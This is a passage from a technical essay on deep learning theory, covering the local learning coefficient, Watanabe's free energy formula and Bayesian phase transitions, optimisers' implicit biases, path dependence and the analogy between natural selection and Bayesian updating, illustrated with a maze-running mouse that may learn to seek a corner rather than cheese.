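For the regular loss w², the acceptable weights lie between −√c and √c, an interval of length 2√c, so λ is ½. For the two-weight loss a² + b², the acceptable weights fill a disc of area πc, so λ is 1. In general, a regular solution with d weights has λ = d/2, so 2λ can be read as an effective number of parameters.

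For a degenerate example, suppose the correct output of the a × b × x model is always zero. The loss is then proportional to a²b², which vanishes whenever either weight is zero. With both weights between −1 and 1, the acceptable region is a cross around the two axes with area

4√c × (1 + ½ log(1/c))

Here m is 2 and λ is only ½, even though there are two weights. At c = 0.0001, the area of the cross is 0.22 and that of the disc is 0.0003. Making c a hundred times smaller divides the disc's area by 100 but the cross's area by only about 7.

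The same calculation shows why a network that uses fewer of its units is simpler in this sense. Suppose a ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the solution needs the unit, the data typically fix all 101 weights except for one rescaling, which adds 50 to the LLC. If the solution doesn't need it, the outgoing weight only has to stay near zero, which adds ½.

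The LLC is defined at a point in weight space, so two weight settings that compute the same function can have different LLCs. The settings with the lowest LLC contribute most of that function's volume when c is small.

Exact values of λ are hard to obtain. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold and calculate it by resolving the singularities of the loss, which is feasible only for small models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work that found the exact values for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, but derives only upper bounds for three-layer networks. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights around the trained solution.

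### The free energy formula

The free energy of a region of weight space is

F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) P(w) dw

where Lₙ(w) is the average negative log-likelihood over the n training examples and the integral runs over the region. The posterior probability of the region is proportional to exp(−F), so a lower free energy means a higher probability. Watanabe's formula approximates it as

F ≈ nL + λ log n

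where L is the loss of the best weights in the region, λ is their LLC and the logarithm is natural.

A rough argument shows where the two terms come from. Weights whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, because the factor exp(−n × excess) is tiny. The remaining weights each contribute about exp(−nL), and their volume is V(1/n), which is about n^(−λ). Multiplying this contribution by the volume and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula.

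The first term penalizes a poor fit to the data and grows in proportion to the number of examples. The second penalizes complexity. A solution with a high LLC works only if many combinations of weights are set precisely, and random weights rarely meet those conditions. The full formula also contains −(m−1) log log n and a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The formula holds for independent examples and a log-likelihood that is analytic in the weights, meaning that a convergent power series describes it locally. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) lists the further conditions, one of which implies that all the best weights in the region make the same predictions.

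The LLC also determines how well a Bayesian learner generalises. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, predictions averaged over the posterior have an expected error of about λ/n, measured as a KL divergence from it. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, that is 0.005 per example.

If two solutions have equal loss, the first terms cancel and the odds in favour of the simpler one are n to the power of the difference between their LLCs. With a difference of 2, the odds are a million to one at 1,000 examples and a hundred million to one at 10,000. *Patterning* (2026) therefore describes the LLC as the quantity that determines which of several equally accurate algorithms the posterior favours.

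The curvature of a minimum has a weaker effect than the LLC. Two regular minima in the same number of dimensions have the same LLC even if their curvatures differ, so curvature affects only the constant remainder. This is why the earlier comparison between curvatures of 1 and 100 gave a fixed ratio of 10^k, while a difference in LLC gives a ratio that grows with the data. The prior over weights does not change with n, but as n grows, weights must be closer to optimal to count toward a solution's volume, and that volume shrinks faster for a complex solution.

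In the mouse example, suppose "go to the corner" has a lower LLC than "go to the cheese" and the two are indistinguishable in training. Collecting more of the same mazes then lowers the posterior probability of "go to the cheese", the intended policy. Levine likewise notes that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution implements the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that fails outside the training distribution.

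### When a complex solution overtakes a simple one

Suppose a complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example and an LLC that is higher by 10. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 10 log n, or n/log n = 1000, which gives a critical sample size of about 9,100. The odds change quickly around that point:

| Examples | Accuracy advantage (0.01n) | Complexity cost (10 log n) | Posterior odds |
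|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 85.2 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1 for the simple solution |
| 9,000 | 90.0 | 91.0 | about 3 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 9,500 | 95.0 | 91.6 | about 30 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 92.1 | about 2,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

This reversal is a Bayesian phase transition, in which almost all of the posterior mass leaves one region of weight space and appears in another. Neither solution changes gradually into the other, and the examples around the 9,100th are no different from the rest. The constant terms can shift the transition. For example, raising the complex solution's constant term by 10 would delay it to about 10,200 examples.

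Suppose the mouse learns by imitating recorded runs, so that its loss is an ordinary negative log-likelihood. If one maze in a hundred distinguishes the two policies and the corner policy's loss is higher by 1 in each such maze, the average gap is 0.01. If the cheese policy also had an LLC higher by 10, the posterior would favour the corner policy until the mouse had seen about 9,100 mazes, including 91 distinguishing ones. In the earlier numerical example, two distinguishing mazes were enough because the prior favoured the corner by only four to one, whereas here the difference in volume favours it by a factor of up to e⁹¹. Elliott and colleagues extend the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret.

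As n grows further, the posterior may pass through a series of solutions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) shows that, if the constants are equal, each transition in the series must reduce the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before. Otherwise the posterior would have skipped the solution between the two transitions.

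### Evidence from a toy model

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a network small enough that they could derive some of the LLCs exactly. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero, compresses them into two and is trained to reconstruct all six. It has 12 weights and six biases. Each input's two weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and in the solutions of interest the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon, such as a hexagon for all six inputs. If the polygon is a pentagon, the network ignores the sixth input.

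Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the loss constrains only 17 of a hexagon's 18 parameters, giving it an LLC of 8.5. In a pentagon, the two weights and the bias of the ignored input can also vary without affecting the loss, which reduces the LLC to 7. The hexagon's loss is 0.0482 and the pentagon's is 0.0687. Based on these numbers alone, the hexagon should overtake the pentagon at about 445 examples. But the hexagon needs larger weights, which the Gaussian prior makes less probable. Chen and colleagues included that effect as a constant of 2.75 and predicted a transition at 601 examples.

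They then sampled the posterior at a range of sample sizes, using ten data sets for each. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction. Below 400 examples, their classification of the samples became unreliable, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from the match there. The test supports the formula at moderate n, but the neglected constant can matter, since including it raised the predicted sample size by about a third.

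Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started one set of runs near a four-cornered solution and another from 400 samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known polygons and their variants, with sudden drops between them. At each drop, the estimated LLC rose, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The estimates were negative for the most degenerate solutions, which is impossible for a true LLC, although Chen and colleagues say the ordering was still correct.

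On this basis they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that if training passes from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same transition at some sample size. They checked the training transitions they had seen against the free energy formula and found that most should have a matching posterior transition. Two cases were inconclusive because the predicted transition fell at a small sample size, where minor changes in the constants could remove it.

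A transition in the posterior need not occur during SGD. The change from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest transition in the posterior, yet Chen and colleagues never observed it during SGD. At 1,000 examples, the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to one in favour of the hexagon over the pentagon, but runs that reached the pentagon did not go on to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that a high barrier or a long distance between the two regions could explain this. Knowing the posterior would therefore not have been enough to predict where these runs ended.

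Researchers have found similar jumps in the estimated LLC in other networks, including transformers. Levine says this work has mostly been limited to fairly small networks and that its validation is preliminary. However, researchers have used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights.

### The LLC and program length

In the previous section, simplicity meant a short description. The LLC is also related to description length, because specifying a solution requires identifying the small part of weight space it occupies. With n examples, this takes about λ log₂ n bits, so an LLC gap of 10 at 9,100 examples corresponds to about 130 bits. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this length grows with the amount of data, because more data justify specifying the weights more precisely.

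Troiani and Murfet make the connection exact in one direction. They use the Solomonoff distribution, an idealised prior over all data that a computer could generate. The probability of a bit string is the chance that a universal computer running a random program produces output that begins with that string. Each such program of ℓ bits contributes 2^(−ℓ) to this probability, so strings with short programs are the most probable. The distribution is incomputable, but mathematicians can prove bounds on it.

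The proof constructs one program that imitates a Bayesian model. The program draws a random cell of weight space according to the prior and uses the weights at the cell's centre to generate the first data point. Before later data points, it divides the cell into smaller ones and picks one at random, so the weights become more precise as data accumulate. The refinement is fast enough that the error in the log-probability of the t-th data point is at most 1/t². The errors sum to at most π²/6, so the probability the program assigns to any data set, however long, is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian model's.

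This program is one of those that contribute to the Solomonoff distribution M. It follows that

−log M(data) ≤ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant

where the constant covers the length of the program, including its description of the model. A network that fits the data well with a low LLC therefore guarantees that the data have a short description.

The inequality doesn't show that a neural network's prior resembles the Solomonoff distribution. That would also require showing that every short program corresponds to weights with a low LLC. A pseudorandom generator is a counterexample to any simple equivalence. A few lines of code may produce its whole output, but a network that cannot find the pattern fits the output no better than noise, so its loss stays high.

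According to a broader hypothesis, deep learning succeeds because it is a tractable search for short programs. Some evidence comes from networks trained to add whole numbers modulo a prime. Levine recounts that a small transformer learned to represent the numbers as waves of different frequencies and add them like angles on a clock, although a table of memorised sums would have fitted the training data equally well. But researchers have reverse-engineered few networks this cleanly, and those few may be unrepresentative.

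The hypothesis also faces two conceptual difficulties. First, programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so a path through weight space can lead from one program to another with no clear boundary between them. Degeneracy might help with this, because a network with unused units acts as a smaller network, and weights can become unused gradually. Second, known ways to approximate Solomonoff's ideal take exponential time, and it is unclear how an algorithm that uses only the local slope of the loss could find short programs efficiently.

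Even for modular addition, the connection between a low LLC and a recognisable algorithm is unproven. Levine poses the open problem of whether every exact solution with the lowest LLC in a simple network for this task uses a single frequency in each contributing unit. The first nontrivial case is addition modulo 5 with only nine hidden units.

### From the posterior to SGD

The main objection to applying this theory to trained networks is that its theorems describe an idealised posterior in the limit of many examples. Levine calls the theory exact for Bayesian learning but "not directly" for SGD. In the free energy formula, n is the number of training examples, but in an ordinary training run the data set is fixed and only the number of steps increases. In grokking, for example, a network fits its training data early and starts to generalise only much later, on the same examples. A formula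 for how the posterior changes with n does not by itself predict whether or when that happens.

Opposing staircases may also arise without any Bayesian selection. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, and for suitable starting weights its training has an exact solution. Each independent pattern in the data has a strength s, and in a network with two matrices, the amount a that the network has learned of it follows

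τ × da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. Starting from a = 0.001, the network learns half of a pattern of strength 2 after 1.9τ and half of one of strength 1 after 3.5τ. When the strengths are far enough apart, the loss falls in steps while the network becomes more complex. This is plain gradient descent in continuous time, with no noise and no sampling from a posterior. The order of learning follows from the small starting weights and the strengths of the patterns.

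The plateaus in this example lie near saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. The LLC is not well defined there, because the volume of weights whose loss is at most c above the saddle's doesn't shrink to zero as c does. One open problem Levine lists is to find the right replacement and prove that it rises as the loss falls.

Proponents of the theory reply that both processes take place on the same loss surface. According to Chen and colleagues, singular points of the loss determine where the posterior concentrates, and critical points also shape the paths of systems that move downhill. They acknowledge that this doesn't imply a necessary relation between the two kinds of transition, and they offer the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. For example, if a network moved to a solution with a lower loss, a lower LLC and a lower constant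 term, the formula would favour the new solution at every sample size. With no critical sample size, that step in training would have no Bayesian antecedent.

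## The view that the optimiser adds its own bias

Researchers who study implicit bias, an update rule's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, hold that volume alone does not determine where training ends. They have proved that in some simple models the update rule selects one solution out of infinitely many. In experiments, two optimisers have also fitted the same network to the same data and produced different functions.

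### Minimum-norm solutions

Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The pairs of weights that fit the example perfectly form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input, so gradient descent from (0, 0) can move only along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). It stops at the weights (1, 2), where this line meets the line of solutions.

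This solution has the smallest norm (length, as a vector). The squares of its weights add up to 5, compared with 10 for the solution (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) states the general result that, on a least-squares problem with many exact solutions, gradient descent from the origin converges to the one with the smallest norm, although the loss contains no penalty on the weights. In general, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. From (4, −2), for example, it again moves in the direction (1, 2), but it ends at (5, 0).

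Other update rules reach other solutions from the same start. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient. Coordinate descent moves only the weight with the largest gradient. With small steps, the results are:

| Update rule | Weights reached from (0, 0) | Quantity minimised | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | sum of squared weights | 1 |
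| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | largest absolute weight | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | sum of absolute weights | 0 |

All three have zero training loss, and the model and its line of solutions are the same in each case.

### Maximum-margin classifiers

Classifiers usually train on the logistic or cross-entropy loss. If some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, this loss has no minimum at finite weights, because scaling up the weights always reduces it. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction affects which class the model chooses.

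Soudry and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the vector with the smallest norm that satisfies w · xₙ ≥ 1 for every example (after flipping the sign of inputs with negative labels). The remainder ρ(t) grows at most as fast as log log t.

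An example with score m contributes about e^(−m) to the loss. If two examples have scores of 1 and 2, the first contributes 2.7 times as much as the second. Once the weights are ten times larger, the scores are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. The gradient then comes almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary, which therefore determine the final direction of the weights. The starting weights become negligible as the weights grow, so the direction approaches the same limit from every start and for every sufficiently small step size.

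Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The training loss falls as 1/t, but the distance from that direction falls only as 1/log t, so the distance remaining after a thousand steps is halved only after a million. Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training error fell from 0.07% to zero and its validation error fell only slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts this rise, because larger weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

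Lyu and Li extended the theorem in 2020 to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. *Position* (2026) recounts that they also saw margins continue to grow in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. But these results measure the margin relative to the norm of the weights, and Soudry and colleagues caution that nobody knows in general what this implies for the function the network computes. A nonlinear network also has many equivalent maximum-margin solutions, so they expect further biases to determine which one training reaches.

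### The implicit penalty on gradients

The mathematics of training is simplest for gradient flow, an idealisation with infinitely small steps. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated what real steps add. They used backward error analysis, which looks for a modified loss whose gradient flow passes through the points that gradient descent visits. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) applies the same method to SGD. For a loss L and step size h, the modified loss is, to first order,

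L + (h/4) ‖∇L‖²

as *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) sets out. For example, let L = w²/2, with w = 1 and h = 0.1. One step of gradient descent moves w to 0.9. Gradient flow on L for a time of 0.1 reaches 0.9048, while gradient flow on the modified loss reaches 0.9003, which is much closer.

Gradient descent thus behaves roughly as if the loss contained a penalty on steep regions. Barrett and Dherin found experimentally that this steers training towards flat minima, and that a developer can strengthen the effect by adding the penalty explicitly. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it is the same at every exact minimum of the full loss and can only affect which one training reaches. In SGD, the penalty applies to the gradient of each batch, which may not be zero at a minimum of the full loss.

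The sign of the effect depends on the optimiser. For Adam, the corresponding term involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) shows that this term typically makes that sum harder to reduce.

### The edge of stability

Large steps also limit how sharply curved a minimum the optimiser can settle in. On a quadratic loss with curvature a, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. For η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 210 the factor is −1.1, so each step takes the weight to the other side of the minimum and 10% further away.

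In 2021, Cohen and co-authors trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using the full data set in every step, and tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), the sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered at or just above that value. This regime is called the edge of stability.

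Gradient descent on a quadratic loss would diverge there, but a network's curvature varies from place to place. Suppose the loss is a(v)u²/2, where u is the oscillating weight and v is another weight that determines the curvature. The gradient with respect to v is a′(v)u²/2. While u oscillates, u² is positive on average, so v moves towards lower curvature until the oscillation dies down. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) builds on this mechanism. Averaging out the oscillations leaves a gradient flow with a penalty on curvature, and the optimiser's settings determine the penalty's form and strength. The paper reports that this flow matches the whole path of training for several optimisers on realistic networks, provided each step uses the full data set. It describes the gradient penalty of Barrett and Dherin as a weaker effect.

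In the earlier example of two minima with curvatures of 1 and 100, a step size of 0.03 puts the limit on curvature at 67, so gradient descent cannot settle in the sharper minimum however wide its basin is. With a step size of 0.01, both minima are stable and the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches. The posterior odds do not depend on the step size. Large steps happen to favour the same minimum as the posterior here, but they do so by ruling out the other minimum instead of weighting the two by volume.

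Theorists have not yet fully extended this account to random batches or to adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Simon and colleagues also list the open problem of how the changes to the path affect what the network learns.

### Why optimisers reach different solutions

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so its first step is a step of sign descent. Muon, a newer optimiser used for large language models, treats each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. Muon makes the nonzero singular values of each update roughly equal, so that weak directions in the gradient count as much as strong ones.

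*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that sign descent converges to the solution with the smallest maximum weight and Muon to the one with the smallest maximum singular value. In an earlier experiment by Soudry and colleagues on a small classification problem, gradient descent approached the maximum-margin direction, but Adam had not done so after two million epochs.

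The choice of optimiser also affects the order in which a network learns patterns. In the deep linear networks of the previous section, gradient descent takes a time proportional to 1/s to learn a pattern of strength s. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compare this with spectral gradient descent, a simplified Muon without momentum. Spectral gradient descent learns all patterns at once and at the same rate, and finishes each in a time proportional to √s. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, the weaker one takes four times as long to learn as the stronger one under gradient descent, but half as long under spectral gradient descent.

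Dragutinović and colleagues then tested whether this affects generalisation. In one experiment, seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in a different way, and a shared hidden layer connected them to seven outputs. The task was the same for every combination of source and output, but the training data covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted the training data perfectly. The network trained with SGD gave correct answers for combinations absent from the training data, and its hidden layer had an effective rank of about 4, the dimension of the underlying task. The network trained with spectral gradient descent had memorised the training combinations separately. Its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank, and it generalised poorly to the remaining combinations.

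Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar result with a two-layer transformer and the full version of Muon. They trained the transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. The SGD-trained model did nearly as well on these as on steps of 2, while the Muon-trained model did badly. Presenting the data in a planned order did not help Muon, but making it learn the weights in a planned order did. This supports their explanation that SGD finds the shared structure because it learns one thing at a time.

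SGD does not always generalise better. In another experiment, every training image of a handwritten digit had an extra pixel whose position also revealed the digit. When the two cues conflicted, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. But when the experimenters made the pixel brighter, Muon reached higher accuracy on images without it. SGD learns the stronger cue first, which helps only if that cue is the intended one. In the mouse example, SGD would likewise learn the corner first if it were a stronger cue than the cheese.

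Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found a case where SGD's bias towards simplicity hurts performance. They trained small networks on clusters of points that are best separated by a bent boundary. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used one of the two informative features, while Adam learned a bent one that used both. Adam also did better than SGD on six benchmark data sets with misleading cues.

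Mingard and colleagues, by contrast, found only second-order differences between optimisers, possibly because their test images came from the same distribution as the training images. The clearest differences here appear on inputs of kinds left out of training. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are small and that they built the tasks to hide part of the data. Different solutions also need not lie in separate basins. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) joins language models trained with AdamW (a version of Adam) and Muon by a path along which the loss on familiar text hardly rises. On unfamiliar text, models along the path had a lower loss than a weighted average of the losses at its two ends.

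### Path dependence

An optimiser can have a strong bias even if its outcome is highly predictable. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from zero always ends at (1, 2) and sign descent always ends at (1.67, 1.67). Bias is separate from path dependence, which is the degree to which the final model depends on random details of a particular run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

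If path dependence is low, mice trained with different random seeds should behave alike even in mazes where the cheese has moved. If it is high, some should go to the corner and others to the cheese. An early habit of turning towards the corner might persist because later training builds on it, so small interventions early in training could have lasting effects.

Comparing finished agents is enough to predict the outcome of training only when path dependence is low. The argument "the corner policy is simpler, so training will produce it" works only if training can reach the simpler policy from wherever it is. That condition failed in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, where SGD runs that reached the pentagon stayed there even though the posterior favoured the hexagon. When path dependence is high, one also needs to know what the agent was like at each earlier stage and which changes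 were easy from there.

Evidence from repeated seeds is mixed. The million runs by Mingard and colleagues mostly ended on the same few dozen functions, which suggests low path dependence for the labels of 100 ordinary test images. When some training labels were random, most runs ended on functions that the posterior sampler did not find, so the seed or the optimiser mattered more. Simon and colleagues cite many findings that networks with different random starts develop similar internal representations, but note that the degree of similarity depends heavily on the measure. Two agents with similar representations may also still pursue different goals.

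Chance events may matter most early in training. Pascanu and colleagues cite work that divides training into a short first stage, when the weights jump between basins, and a much longer second stage, when they stay within a single, roughly convex region. A different optimiser can lead the weights to a different basin during the first stage.

The scale of the network's output at the start of training also has lasting effects. Simon and colleagues show this with a network of 200 hidden units trained to imitate one with three. With the output multiplied by 0.1, the weights moved a long way and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With the output multiplied by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved. This effect depends on a setting that the developer controls, so it can be strong even if every seed gives the same result.

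An agent can also be trained with more than one optimiser. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports a mismatch when a model pretrained with Adam is fine-tuned with Muon, and attributes it to the optimisers' different biases.

### Which of these biases a prior can express

The minimum-norm bias is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and for linear models the match extends beyond the most probable solution to the whole posterior. Suppose the two starting weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ². Gradient descent changes only the part of the weights that lies in the direction (1, 2) and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The end points therefore follow a Gaussian along the line of solutions, with centre (1, 2) and variance σ². This is the posterior for a Gaussian prior with variance σ² and noiseless data. So in this case, where the starting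 weights are drawn from the prior, gradient descent samples exactly from the posterior, even though each run's result depends on its starting point.

The maximum-margin bias corresponds to a prior only as a point estimate. Soudry and colleagues cite an older result that a vanishingly small weight decay, which amounts to a very broad Gaussian prior, selects the same classifier. For the two positive examples (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), any direction within a range of about 127 degrees classifies both correctly. A posterior sampler with a uniform prior over directions and a 0–1 likelihood would return all of these directions equally often, while gradient descent always converges to the middle one.

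The optimiser's effect can sometimes also be treated as part of the prior. In the two-weight example, sign descent selects the most probable solution under a prior that assigns lower probability as the largest absolute weight increases. But this requires a separate prior for each optimiser, so the architecture and starting weights alone no longer determine the prior. For Adagrad, Soudry and colleagues report that the final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

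Pascanu and colleagues describe an optimiser whose effect they think no standard additive penalty can reproduce. It scales each weight's step by a power of the weight's size, so small weights hardly move and the solution tends to be sparse. If the step is proportional to the weight, training in the two-weight example goes from (0.1, 0.1) to about (0.48, 2.26), and from (0.001, 0.001) to about (0.05, 2.48). Their claim is too strong for linear models with positive weights, where the same solutions are selected by a penalty whose strength shrinks to zero, namely the sum over the weights of w log(w/w₀) − w. But this penalty depends on the starting weight w₀, so it is a fixed prior only if the start is fixed too.

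The penalties on gradients and curvature are not priors, because a prior is fixed before the data arrive. Gradients and curvature are properties of the training loss, so the penalties change whenever the data change, and they also depend on the step size. Writing the penalties into the formula for the posterior as an extra factor would not make them priors.

The order of the data matters even in the two-weight example, and no prior can express its effects. If we add a second training example with input (1, 0) and target 3, only the weights (3, 1) fit both examples. If gradient descent starts from zero and trains on the original example until it fits, then only on the new one, it ends at (3, 2). In the reverse order, it ends at (3.4, 0.8). Bayes' rule with noiseless data gives (3, 1) in either order.

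Real networks show the same failure. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of digits, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the network was accurate only on the last pair, but with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, it kept some accuracy on the earlier pairs. The choice of optimiser therefore affects how much the order of the data influences the final network.

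## The view that selection in a population is Bayesian updating

Selection changes how common each type in a population is, and in the simplest model this change follows a rule with the same form as Bayes' rule. The make-up of the first generation corresponds to the prior, and the make-up of a later generation to the posterior. The match is exact only if there is no mutation, the population is infinite, and a type's fitness does not depend on how common the types are. Methods that evolve neural networks violate most of these conditions, and some of them are closer to gradient descent with noise than to Bayesian updating.

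### The replicator equation beside Bayes' rule

Let xᵢ be the share of type i in a population and fᵢ its fitness, the average number of offspring that each individual of the type leaves. The discrete replicator equation gives the type's share in the next generation:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄, where f̄ = Σ xⱼ × fⱼ

Bayes' rule, with its denominator written out, is

P(hᵢ | D) = P(hᵢ) × P(D | hᵢ) / P(D), where P(D) = Σ P(hⱼ) × P(D | hⱼ)

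The terms match one for one:

| Replicator equation | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Share before selection, xᵢ | Prior, P(hᵢ) |
| Fitness, fᵢ | Likelihood, P(D given hᵢ) |
| Mean fitness, f̄ | Probability of the data, P(D) |
| Share after selection, xᵢ′ | Posterior, P(hᵢ given D) |

Suppose three types have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying each share by its fitness gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to the mean fitness of 1.9. Dividing each product by 1.9 gives new shares of 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers for a prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and likelihoods of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, because only the ratios of the likelihoods matter.

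Over several generations, fitnesses multiply as the likelihoods of independent data do. After ten generations the third type has a share of 99.85%. Because fitnesses multiply, a type's long-run success depends on the geometric mean of its fitness. A type whose fitness alternates between 3 and 0.5 grows by a factor of 1.5 every two generations, while one with a constant fitness of 1.5 grows by a factor of 2.25, even though the first type has the higher arithmetic mean.

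Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently noticed the match between selection and Bayesian updating. Shalizi used it to find theorems about Bayesian inference when every available hypothesis is false. Under certain conditions, the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions have the lowest KL divergence per observation from the true process. In evolutionary terms, a population under selection in a fluctuating environment comes to consist of the types with the highest long-run fitness and loses diversity in the process.

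Shalizi claims only that Bayesian updating "also follows the replicator equation", not that everything that follows the equation is doing inference. Savings accounts with different interest rates follow it too, if one tracks each account's share of the total, without doing any inference. Selection is inference only if fitness is the probability of some evidence under a hypothesis, and in the training of agents this depends on the developer's selection rule. If two agents earn rewards of 1 and 2, an algorithm that assigns offspring in proportion to reward favours the second by 2 to 1, while one that uses the exponential of the reward favours it by 2.7 to 1. Each rule defines a different likelihood, so the same rewards lead to different posteriors.

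### Mutation

If 10% of each type's offspring mutate, half into each of the other two types, the shares in the example after selection and mutation are 0.274, 0.318 and 0.408 instead of 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. No fixed set of likelihoods would make Bayes' rule reproduce this process, because the required ratio changes with the shares. For this generation it is 1 : 1.94 : 3.73. Under Bayes' rule with fixed likelihoods, the third type's share approaches 1, but with mutation the shares settle at about 0.07, 0.09 and 0.84. Mutation can also bring back a type that has died out, whereas Bayes' rule never raises a hypothesis's probability from zero.

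Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, showed that selection combined with mutation still has a Bayesian interpretation, but for a different problem, inference in a hidden Markov model. In such a model, an unobserved state changes at random with known probabilities, and each time step supplies some evidence about it. A Bayesian observer alternates between reweighting the possible states by the new evidence and spreading the probability to allow for the state's next change. Selection corresponds to the reweighting and mutation to the spreading. The population's distribution after mutation is therefore the observer's prediction of the next state, and its distribution after selection is the observer's estimate of the current state, known as the filtering distribution.

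An observer who expects the state to keep changing has reason to discount old evidence. Akyıldız therefore argues that evolution tracks its environment and does not learn in the statistical sense of fitting a fixed model to all the data. Suppose two types start with equal shares, and the first is twice as fit as the second for twenty generations, then half as fit for twenty more. Under selection alone, the shares return to a half each. If 10% of each type also mutates into the other in every generation, the second type ends with a share of about 82%, and the first twenty generations have almost no effect on the result. With mutation, a population of agents therefore gives recent training environments more weight than earlier ones, whereas Bayes' rule for a fixed hypothesis weighs them all equally.

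Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, concludes that mutation breaks the analogy with Bayesian learning and proposes a different one. A mutant offspring and its unmutated parent resemble the treated and control subjects of a trial. They share nearly all their genes and their environment, and the mutation is random with respect to its effect on fitness, so the difference in their fitness measures the mutation's causal effect. The change in mean fitness over a generation then splits exactly into two parts:

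Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄ + E[f × τ]/f̄

Here τ is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of a type's offspring. In the example, the variance of fitness is 1.29, so selection raises mean fitness by 1.29/1.9, or 0.68. The value of τ is 0.2 for the least fit type, whose fitness has little room to fall, 0.05 for the middle type and −0.25 for the fittest. Weighted by share and fitness, these effects lower the mean by 0.04, to 2.54.

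This formula is a case of the Price equation, which, as Iacovacci acknowledges, is an identity that holds whatever its terms are called. The causal interpretation requires a static environment and asexual reproduction, and the exact result assumes an infinite population. The causal interpretation concerns what each mutation contributes, while the hidden Markov model describes how the whole distribution of types changes, and both can be true of the same population.

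### Finite populations and drift

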